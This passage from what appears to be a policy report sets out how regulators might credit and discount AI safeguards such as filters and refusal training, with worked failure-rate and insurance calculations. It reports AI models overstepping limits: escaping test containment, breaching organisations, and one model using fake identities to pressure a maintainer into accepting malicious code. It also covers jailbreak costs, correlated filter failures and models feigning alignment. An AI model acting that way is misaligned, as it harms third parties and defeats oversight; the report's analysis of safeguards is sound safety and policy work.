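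0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

The filter seems to cut the harm by a factor of 100, but allowing for theft of the weights reduces this to about 17. Even a perfect filter would leave 5% of the harm, so this developer would gain more from protecting the weights than from improving the filter. If the developer publishes the weights, the filter offers almost no protection against someone determined to misuse them.

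OpenAI's internal tests show that the gap also exists inside a company. The models in the Hugging Face incident were "operating under reduced safeguards". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but even if it is right, the guardrails that applied to customers' use did not cover the internal tests.

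Many physical safeguards also cover only one route to an accident, so LOPA credits a layer only for accidents it can stop. A regulator could treat AI filters the same way, giving a filter credit against misuse by customers but none against theft or internal use.

### The missing failure record

Hauge and colleagues used about 12,000 maintenance notifications to estimate how often valves fail together, and banks have decades of bond prices. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safeguards. The OECD's entry on the Anthropic incidents, for example, describes what happened but gives no failure rate.

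Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected runs, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That gives a rough rate of one in 23,500.

This isn't a PFD, because most of those runs may never have tested the containment. If only 60 of them had the misconfiguration and gave the model a reason to go outside it, the failure rate under those conditions was 10%. The count could also be incomplete. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, and that Anthropic found the cases only after OpenAI's disclosure.

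Companies can also fail to learn from near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. An analyst relying on formal failure records would have judged the safeguards too favourably, as with the sticking gauge at Buncefield.

Outside reviewers may not see the whole record either. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier.

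Supporters of credit can reply that other fields also began with little data. American nuclear plant owners had almost no failure rates for portable pumps until they pooled their test records. AI developers can collect results much faster, since Anthropic's review covered over 4,000 times as many runs as the NRC's 33 mock attacks in 2025. Untried methods are a harder problem, because a million attempts with known methods give a regulator little evidence about a new one.

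### Changes within weeks

A dike changes little from year to year, but a developer can change a model or its filter in a few weeks, and attackers can change their methods just as fast. The behaviour that led to July's Hugging Face breach had appeared in May, so a developer that tested its containment every April would not have detected it before the breach.

Programmes designed for physical attacks move more slowly. Under CFATS, sites in the top two tiers had to submit new data every two years, and those in the other two every three. The NRC has been reducing its checks even on digital systems. In April 2026 its commissioners approved cybersecurity inspections every three years instead of every two, although cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at American nuclear plants in 2025. A three-year interval may suit old control systems that rarely change, but it would be far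 too long for AI models.

Banking is a better model, because many banks revalue collateral daily and apply a larger haircut if they do so less often. The formula for hidden valve failures gives a sense of how much the interval matters. If a new attack defeats a filter four times a year on average, and the developer finds and fixes the weakness at the next test, monthly testing leaves the filter broken for roughly

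4 × (1/12) / 2 = 17% of the time.

Weekly testing would reduce this to about 4%, assuming every test includes the new attack. A developer can include it only by following what attackers are doing.

### One flaw for every user

If 100 plants each have a valve that fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, about one valve will fail when all 100 are needed. If the valves instead share a hidden flaw that shows up in 1% of emergencies, usually none will fail, but occasionally all 100 will. The average number of failures is the same, but the worst case is far more serious when the flaw is shared. A filter that screens every request to a popular AI model is much closer to the valves with a shared flaw.

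Developers can also depend on the same suppliers. All three incidents Anthropic reported involved outside test environments. If several developers used the same outside tester and a regulator gave each of them separate credit for it, the regulator would be relying on one firm several times.

These common-cause failures resemble the banks' dependence on AIG and the use of identical software in every channel of a reactor's protection system. The same remedies could apply, either limiting reliance on one safeguard or adding a second that works differently.

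Central control also lets a developer that offers its model only through an API correct a filter for every customer in a day, while replacing a faulty type of valve at 100 plants could take months. This speed is a reason to give credit for the filter if the developer notices the flaw quickly. The developer can't make the same correction to weights that people have already downloaded.

### Harm without a common unit

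Bank regulators measure losses in money, the NRC measures radiation doses in rem, and Seveso III uses tonnes as a rough proxy for danger. AI has no equivalent unit. The EU's Code of Practice covers risks as different as biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, and there is no accepted way to compare the harm from one with the harm from the other.

CFATS shows that a regulator can compare quite different attacks if they share an outcome. CISA used potential deaths to score all its scenarios, which included an explosion at a site, stolen chemicals in a subway and a contaminated rail car. California's AI law similarly defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Neither measure works well for manipulation, which may harm a country without killing anyone or destroying property.

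A crediting rule may not need a common unit of harm, however. If a filter stops 90% of the attempts to get help with cyberattacks that would otherwise succeed, it cuts that risk by about 90%, whether the harm is measured in dollars or in hours without electricity. This holds only if the attempts that get through are as harmful, on average, as the ones it stops. If the remaining 10% come from the most skilled attackers, they could cause most of the damage.

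A regulator needs a common unit for comparing risks if it lets a developer offset weak protection against one risk with strong protection against another. It can avoid needing one by assessing each type of risk separately, as Seveso III does with its separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. A developer would then get credit for its cyber filter only against cyber risks.

### Which differences rule out credit

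Only two of the differences justify refusing credit altogether, and each does so only for certain safeguards or uses.

| Difference | Effect on credit |
|---|---|
| A filter doesn't cover every route | No credit for a filter on published weights, or against theft and unfiltered internal use |
| The model may act against its containment | No credit, against that danger, for a safeguard that needs the model's cooperation |
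| There is no long failure record | A larger haircut |
| One flaw can affect every user | A larger haircut, and a cap on reliance on one safeguard |
| Attackers search for weaknesses | Testing by skilled attackers with many attempts |
| Models and attacks change quickly | Frequent tests, with credit that expires |
| Harm has no common unit | A separate test for each kind of risk |

The entry on attackers is the most debatable. The NRC doesn't require a reactor's guards to defeat every conceivable enemy, and it has changed its definition of the threat as new dangers emerged. A regulator could treat AI filters the same way, though a critic could argue that filters should earn no credit because nobody can measure a defence against methods that don't exist yet. That objection is much stronger for an attack by a well-funded state than for misuse by ordinary customers, and a rule could give filters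 credit only for protecting against customer misuse.

Rapid change could also call for a larger haircut if a developer can't test often enough. The developer could then choose between paying for more tests and accepting less credit.

The table has to apply to a particular danger because the same safeguard can deserve credit against one danger and not another. Refusal training, for example, can earn credit against customers who ask for harmful help, provided the developer keeps control of the weights. It should earn none as a barrier against a model that is already acting against its instructions, because it depends on that same model behaving as trained.

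## Deciding which AI safeguards qualify and how to verify them

A regulator could build a crediting rule for AI in five steps. The order matters because officials can learn little from testing a filter until they have decided which harm it should stop and what the developer gains if it works.

### Step 1: Choose what the credit can lower

The regulator can keep a model's designation fixed and let safeguards reduce some of the duties that come with it, much as a bank with collateral holds less capital but remains a regulated bank. Or it can let safeguards move the model into a lower class, as EPA does with Program 1.

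A fixed designation suits AI better, mainly because it limits how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a new jailbreak defeats a credited filter on a random day. If the model is still in the top class and is tested monthly, the problem goes undetected for about two weeks on average. If the model has left the class and is reviewed yearly, the average is six months.

The credit also shouldn't reduce the duties that keep the safeguard working. Suppose developers in the top class must report incidents, secure the weights, give testers access, carry €500 million of liability insurance and wait 90 days between notifying the regulator and releasing a model. Credit could reduce the insurance or the wait. If it reduced the testing, the rule would repeat the weakness of Program 1, where having a dike can exempt its owner from the duty to maintain it.

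The argument for letting safeguards lower a model's designation is that this offers a much larger reward, which could matter most to small developers. The argument is strongest for a developer that removes dangerous material from the training data, but this developer doesn't need credit to reach a lower class. If skilled evaluators try to restore the missing ability and fail, the model's unmitigated risk is low, and the regulator can classify it on that basis.

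### Step 2: Measure the risk with safeguards off

Testers can switch off a filter, but they can't switch off refusals, which are trained into the model's weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so no earlier version without refusals exists. In that case, the developer has to build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

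Such tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, it had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access. The Institute's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

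Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in nine of its 43 runs. These figures don't give a general failure rate, because errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible within its rules. But the Institute admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. A regulator should require both before anyone tests a model with its safeguards off.

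The regulator also has to set the computing budget for the test. The UK AI Security Institute has found that a model's measured capability changes when testers raise the usual cap on computing. A developer that tests with a small budget could therefore understate the unmitigated risk, so the budget should at least match the computing a likely attacker could use.

If the unprotected model can't help anyone cause the harm, the developer can rely on that finding alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. If the model can help, testers repeat the measurement with the safeguards on, and the difference between the two results is the safeguards' effect, which might earn credit.

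### Step 3: Name the harm pathway

A harm pathway specifies who causes the harm, how they get to use the model and what they do with it. For example, a customer with no hacking experience might use the developer's API to write a computer virus. A criminal group that steals the weights and runs the model on its own machines follows a different pathway, even if it writes the same virus.

A misuse filter can earn credit for reducing misuse by customers, but not misuse by people who steal the model. To earn credit against theft, the developer would need evidence about its computer security, such as how many employees can copy the weights.

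The regulator should require a separate claim for each pathway. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the Institute's published results, which show that protection varies substantially between developers and between types of misuse. Good results against requests about biological weapons are therefore weak evidence of protection against requests about hacking.

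### Step 4: Apply the eligibility tests

Banking, chemical and nuclear rules suggest six tests:

1. The developer controls the safeguard for everyone on the pathway.
2. The developer can't withdraw or weaken it at will. Banks apply this test to guarantors. For AI, the developer would have to notify the regulator before any change, and lose the credit if the change weakens the safeguard.
3. It is specific, meaning that it can stop the named harm by itself.
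4. It is independent of the other safeguards that earn credit.
5. It works in the conditions of the harm, as a dike must survive the collapse of the tank. For misuse, those conditions include a determined attacker.
6. An outsider can audit it.

The table applies the tests to misuse by customers when the model stays on the developer's servers.

| Test | Refusal training | Input and output filters | Identity checks | Staged access | Removal of dangerous data |
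|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes | Partly, as they rely on documents from others | Yes | Yes |
| Not cancellable at will | Partly, as a new version may refuse less | Only with a notice rule | Only with a notice rule | Only with a notice rule | Yes, for a finished model |
| Specific | Yes | Yes | No, as a verified customer can still misuse the model | Partly, as it stops only people without access | Yes, if the subject is separable |
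| Independent | Doubtful, as one jailbreak may also beat the filter | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | No, if it relies on the identity checks | Mostly |
| Works under attack | Needs testing | Needs testing | Weak against stolen accounts | Weak against stolen accounts | Weak if users supply the missing material |
| Auditable | Yes, by attack | Yes, by attack and from logs | Yes, from records and with false applicants | Yes, from the customer list | Partly, as the data are vast |

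The cancellation test is hardest for filters to pass. The Institute could run its July challenge only because developers can turn their filters off for a chosen partner. That is reasonable for a government tester, but a developer could do the same for a large customer, and the filter's test results would then not apply to that customer's use.

Identity checks don't qualify as a separate safeguard, but they make account bans more effective because a banned user can't easily open a new account. The regulator can therefore assess the filter, the bans and the identity checks as one safeguard. Refusals and filters should also count as one safeguard until a test shows that filters usually stop the attacks that get past refusals. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, against the best-defended systems.

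Staged access means releasing a model to a few vetted customers before anyone else. A developer can earn credit for this while the restriction lasts, but the credit has to shrink as more people get access.

Removing dangerous data looks most like a passive safeguard, because nothing has to detect a request or switch on. Refusal training also needs no separate device, but it is closer to an active safeguard because the model still has to recognise a harmful request. Filters and identity checks are clearly active.

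The label "passive" fits AI safeguards badly because it was designed for accidents, whereas an attacker can deliberately undo a passive safeguard. In October 2026 the Institute reported that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning. The result may not apply to chatbots, since these are specialised biological models. Filters on a deployed model are also quicker to repair, because removing something that data filtering missed may require retraining the model. For AI, it is more useful to know who could remove a safeguard, and with how much effort, than whether it is passive.

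### Step 5: Verify that the safeguard works

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) gives developers a procedure for evaluating their safeguards. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards that block harmful answers, keep attackers out of the system, or maintain the other safeguards. It collects evidence of how well they work, plans regular reassessment, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence.

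The procedure is voluntary and has no pass mark, so the regulator would have to set one. It also doesn't cover security against theft, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have no evidence of that security.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer's safeguards are refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans, daily repairs and rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

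Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps an attacker would take. A red team, a group hired to attack the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. For each member, testers plot a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Testers replace bans with a time penalty based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

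The attackers in this case are individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the red team has to be at least as capable as they are. The developer hires contractors who have evaded safeguards before and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. Members of the public can also take part, but they earn money only if they succeed. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, and everyone may use whatever a real attacker could, including jailbreaks bought on the black market. The work continues for as long as the model is on sale.

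The developer then converts time into risk:

risk = attempts a year × average chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success if they persist long enough. An attempt takes 60 days with an unprotected model, and half of the novices persist that long, so 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 attack a year succeeds. If safeguards add 90 days and 5% of the novices persist for the full 150, the number of successful attacks falls to 0.1 a year. Suppose there would be 0.04 a year with no AI model. The model then adds 0.96 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.06 with them.

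The risk model's weak point is the share of attackers who persist, because a red team can't measure it and the developer has to ask experts. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 150 days, the estimate of added attacks almost triples, to 0.16 a year. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A regulator should therefore base the pass mark on the time needed to evade the safeguards, which testers can measure, and use the risk estimate only as a check.

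The example also covers only slow attacks. Its developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a jailbreak defeated every safeguard, so a correction within a month would have come in time. Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests could cause serious harm.

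A test that finds no failures does not prove that a safeguard is reliable either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this point about its own tests of the model's behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to know whether results hold outside the settings that evaluators tested. Credit should therefore apply only to the version, pathway and type of attacker tested.

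### Who could do the checking

California has passed a law, Assembly Bill 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. A companion law, Senate Bill 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' digest of AB 1405 before it became law, a state agency could investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. These powers are useful for a crediting rule because an auditor that approves a bad filter would risk losing all its work in the state.

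From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the state's AI safety law and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be rehired.

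These audits would not be enough for credit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that they check each company against its own standard, so a developer with a weak standard can pass. The public gets only a summary, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. A regulator that gives credit would need to read the full report and set the standard itself.

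The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 comes closer to the right test because it commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether their controls function as intended. It also commits them to have an independent board committee oversee repairs. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole", though her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on them.

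Embedded evaluators see more than visiting auditors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. The METR employees can't see customer data or model architecture. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier need the company's approval to publish anything.

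OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised.

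Accenture, another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also has a financial conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from evaluators who oppose such arrangements. METR doesn't have this kind of partnership, but Anthropic still decides whether METR may stay.

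According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. An evaluator such as METR can publish a criticism, but it can't withdraw regulatory credit or stop a release.

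The UK Institute is a public body and doesn't compete for developers' fees, but it relies on their cooperation to test models without filters. It said early on that its evaluations were not meant as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe" (reported in techUK, 2024). A regulator could use the Institute's measurements and decide for itself which safeguards qualify. For routine work, the regulator could choose testers from a registry like California's and pay them from a levy on developers. The developer would then have no say in who tests its safeguards or whether those testers get more work.

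### When to test again

A test result should expire after a fixed period even if nothing seems to have changed, because attackers may have found a method that nobody has reported. Some events should end the period early:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further or gives it new tools | Repeat the tests with safeguards off and on |
| The developer changes a filter or exempts a customer from it | Retest the filter, and suspend credit for the exempt use |
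| Someone publishes or sells a jailbreak that works | Retest every safeguard it might defeat |
| An incident or near miss occurs, including at another developer with a similar safeguard or the same supplier | Find out whether the cause is shared, then retest |
| Someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them | End the credit for filters, identity checks and staged access on that pathway |
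| Attackers can afford much more computing than the test allowed | Repeat the tests with a larger budget |

The developer should have to report these events, but its records may be incomplete, so the regulator also needs its own sources, such as outsiders rewarded for finding jailbreaks. At Buncefield, supervisors only sometimes logged the sticking gauge as a fault.

The deadline for a retest depends on how quickly harm could follow. If a jailbreak would take three months to push risk over the limit, and testers may need two weeks to notice it, the developer has about 11 weeks to repair the safeguard or restrict access. If a single afternoon with an unprotected model could cause the harm, a retest will come too late. For that kind of harm, the safeguard should earn credit only if it has held up against attackers who had months to prepare and if the developer can cut off access within minutes.

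## Setting the discount on an AI safeguard

After testers have attacked an eligible safeguard, the regulator must decide how much of the measured effect to credit. No table of haircuts exists for AI safeguards. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how they compare. The rates, haircuts and sums of money in the following example are therefore illustrative.

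### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help past a filter, and the filter blocks them all. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a filter that misses 1% of attempts would block all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 1% figure is the upper bound at 95% confidence. When a filter blocks every attempt, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a miss.

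A 1% bound on the failure rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. To bound that chance at 5%, the testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a failure.

The regulator also has to define what counts as a failure. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. One safeguard, an AI model acting as a judge, missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals to a human counted as stopping the action, and 9.8% if they didn't. A developer that has nobody to review referrals should get credit based on the 9.8% miss rate.

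### Why the bound fails against attackers

The calculation works only if future attempts resemble those in the test, and attackers have good reason to try other methods. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests of seven safeguards on two small, older language models. On one model, a filter cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same filter, with a thirtieth of the search effort. If the 3% had been nine failures in 300 independent trials, the upper bound would have been about 5%. More trials of the first attack would have tightened that bound without making it more relevant to the second.

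A new subject can have the same effect without any attacker. One safeguard Yang tested uses 174 rules to look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that its developers had used to improve it, but 53% in a third that covered other subjects, such as cloud services.

Evaluations of leading models often report how much effort an attack takes, which is more useful than a failure rate when attackers can keep trying. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding a jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. An average failure rate doesn't show that a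 safeguard can go from working well to hardly working at all once an attacker finds one.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak for four models. Testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. They jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and a jailbreak in Grok's weakest area cost $24.

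### Two filters that share some of their misses

Suppose a developer screens every request with two filters, and each misses 5% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, they jointly miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they share a fifth of their misses, the beta-factor formula for paired valves gives

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 1.16%.

Someone with 100 independent attempts then has a 69% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 22% if the filters fail independently. The table also includes a case in which the filters share half of their misses.

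| Misses that the filters share | Joint miss rate | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 2.5% | 22% |
| A fifth | 1.16% | 11% | 69% |
| Half | 2.56% | 23% | 93% |

Limiting the number of attempts helps more than adding another filter. If the filters share a fifth of their misses, a third filter with the same weakness lowers the 69% only to about 64%. Banning each user after ten attempts lowers it to 11%, as long as banned users can't come back. But real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows, and one who keeps repeating the same request will succeed less often.

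If both filters are AI models, assuming they share half their misses fits Yang's results better than assuming they share a fifth. Two AI judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. By the beta-factor formula, they shared about 46% of their misses. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference.

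The rule layer combined much better with a judge. One such pair jointly missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This is encouraging for developers who combine different kinds of safeguard, but it rests on seven joint misses, and Yang does not claim to have established independence. Nobody was adapting to the safeguards in this study either. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them and then have only the judge to get past.

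Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks that adapted to the safeguards. They combined the results of separate tests on each layer into an estimate for the whole system. In every comparison precise enough to judge, more attacks got through the assembled system than they had estimated. The system also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. A regulator should therefore base credit on tests of the complete system. It should also record refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a developer could earn credit with a filter that blocks nearly everything.

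The reason the failures coincide is less clear. Some harmful answers are easy to get from a model whatever protects it, so every safeguard looks weak on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this explained 71% of the association between most of their safeguards. Yang's estimates for the AI judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The cause doesn't change how many attacks get through today, but it affects the remedy. If the requests themselves are the problem, buying the second filter from another company won't help much.

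### Shared weaknesses in training methods

Developers may also claim several layers of protection inside the model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which of seven general conditions could make each of seven methods for making AI systems safe fail. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developer's goals. Another is that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

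Three of the methods share almost all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In another, a second AI model gives the ratings. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three start from a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. A developer that used both human and AI ratings to train refusals would therefore have a weak case for counting them as two independent safeguards.

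Other combinations look better in theory. Dung and Mai discuss combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. Together they avoid almost all the listed weaknesses, although both could fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained by debate, and it isn't certain that the two methods are compatible.

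This analysis is much weaker evidence than a test, since it rests on the judgement of two researchers who call it highly exploratory. It also deals more with models that might cause harm themselves than with customers who misuse them. A regulator could use it to decide which claims of independence need testing, but not to set a percentage.

### A haircut for shared failures

Suppose a regulator requires €500 million of liability insurance, with €300 million for misuse by customers and €200 million for misuse after someone steals the model's weights. The regulator reduces the €300 million by the share of attackers that the safeguards stop. The developer has the two filters that each miss 5%, and bans users after ten attempts.

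The regulator could set the discount by assuming that two safeguards share some of their misses. If it assumes that two AI filters share half of their misses, 23% of attackers would get through within ten attempts, so the credit would start at 77%. A developer that treated the filters as independent would claim almost 98%. The regulator could assume fewer shared misses for a rule layer and an AI filter, provided that testers know the rules and try to get around them.

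Yang's results give little support for discounting two filters from the same vendor more heavily than two from different vendors, at least for ordinary misses. But a shared vendor creates another danger, because one faulty update could weaken both filters on the same day. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a different version of the model from the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the only sign was the version recorded with each answer. It would be sensible to require developers to keep such records, and to give the second filter no credit if the same vendor can change both without notice.

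### Credit that runs out

The credit should also fall as the last test gets older. Basel's square-root-of-time formula doesn't suit a filter, because it assumes many small, independent changes. A filter may work steadily for weeks, then stop almost nothing once someone finds a jailbreak.

A better starting point is the chance that nobody has yet defeated the safeguard. If new attacks defeat it λ times a year on average, that chance after t years is

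e^(−λt).

If a safeguard is defeated four times a year on average, the chance that it is still undefeated is 72% after one month and 37% after three. The discounts are therefore 28% and 63%. Multiplying the one-month discount by the square root of three would give only 49% for three months, which is too small. In the example, the filters' credit falls from 77% to 55% a month after the test. Passing a new test restores the credit.

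However, the rate λ won't stay constant. In early December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, one of them in just over five hours. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as finding "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The test used a simulated company network with no defenders, so it doesn't show that the models could defeat filters. But AISI also saw the models do original security research, and similar abilities could help people look for jailbreaks. A value of λ based on last year's attacks could easily be too low.

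A regulator could instead give full credit for 30 days after each test and none afterwards. This is easier to administer and needs no estimate of λ, but unlike gradual expiry, it would not reward a developer for testing on day 10 instead of day 29. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing because extrapolating between occasional tests is difficult, and suggest that a permanent reward scheme for reported jailbreaks could provide it.

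### A cap, and pathways without credit

A cap protects the public if the regulator has underestimated shared failures or the speed of new attacks. The regulator can use the testing interval to estimate roughly how high the cap could be. If the filters are defeated four times a year and tested monthly, they are broken about 17% of the time, so they can't stop more than about 83% of attackers spread evenly over the year, however well they work the rest of the time. Because the regulator can't be sure how often the filters will be defeated, it might set the cap at 60%.

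In the example, testing every week instead of every month would raise the credit just before a new test from 55% to 71%, but the cap would hold it at 60%. The main objection to a cap is that a developer who reaches it gains nothing from further improvement, like a bank at the output floor. The regulator could raise the cap as evidence accumulates, which is safer than starting high and having to withdraw credit from developers who rely on it.

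The filters earn nothing against theft, so the €200 million for that pathway stays in place. With monthly testing, the calculation just before the next test is as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of attackers stopped, if the filters share half of their misses | 77% |
| Chance that the filters still work after a month | 72% |
| Credit, which is below the 60% cap | 55% |
| Reduction in the €300 million for misuse by customers | €166 million |
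| Reduction in the €200 million for theft | None |
| Insurance still required | €334 million |

The requirement would have been only about €12 million if the regulator had set no cap, treated the filters as independent, ignored the age of the test and applied the credit to both pathways. Most of the difference comes from assumptions that testing each filter separately would not have checked.

### Penalties after incidents

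The Basel rules double a bank's assumed holding period after repeated disputes over collateral, even if no loss has occurred. Similarly, if a developer leaves a known jailbreak unrepaired past a deadline, an AI regulator could count each day since the last test as two for the next six months, without having to prove that anyone had used the jailbreak. In the example, the credit after a month would fall from 55% to 40%, and the required insurance would rise by about €47 million.

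A penalty for every jailbreak would give developers a reason not to look for them. A developer that promptly finds, reports and repairs a jailbreak should therefore lose credit only until the safeguard passes a new test. The penalty should apply to late repairs and concealed failures.

The size of the penalty could depend on how severe the jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

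The scale would need changes before a regulator could use it to set penalties. It measures how much capability a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, including from other AI models with fewer safeguards, so one developer's weak safeguards could lower the score of a jailbreak of another developer's model. This is reasonable for deciding which flaw to repair first, but a penalty should depend on what the developer's own safeguard failed to stop. The companies behind the Forum would also be among those paying the penalties.

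### Fixed tables and developers' own models

The regulator could publish one table of haircuts for all developers or let each developer estimate its own, much as banks use either standard risk weights or internal models. A table is easy to apply, hard to manipulate, and gives developers with the same safeguards the same credit. But it also rewards developers for whatever its categories describe, whether or not it helps. If filters from different vendors got a smaller haircut, developers would buy from different vendors, even though Yang found little benefit from doing so.

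A table also can't be based on simple features of a model, such as its capability. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into building and testing them, so each system needs its own test.

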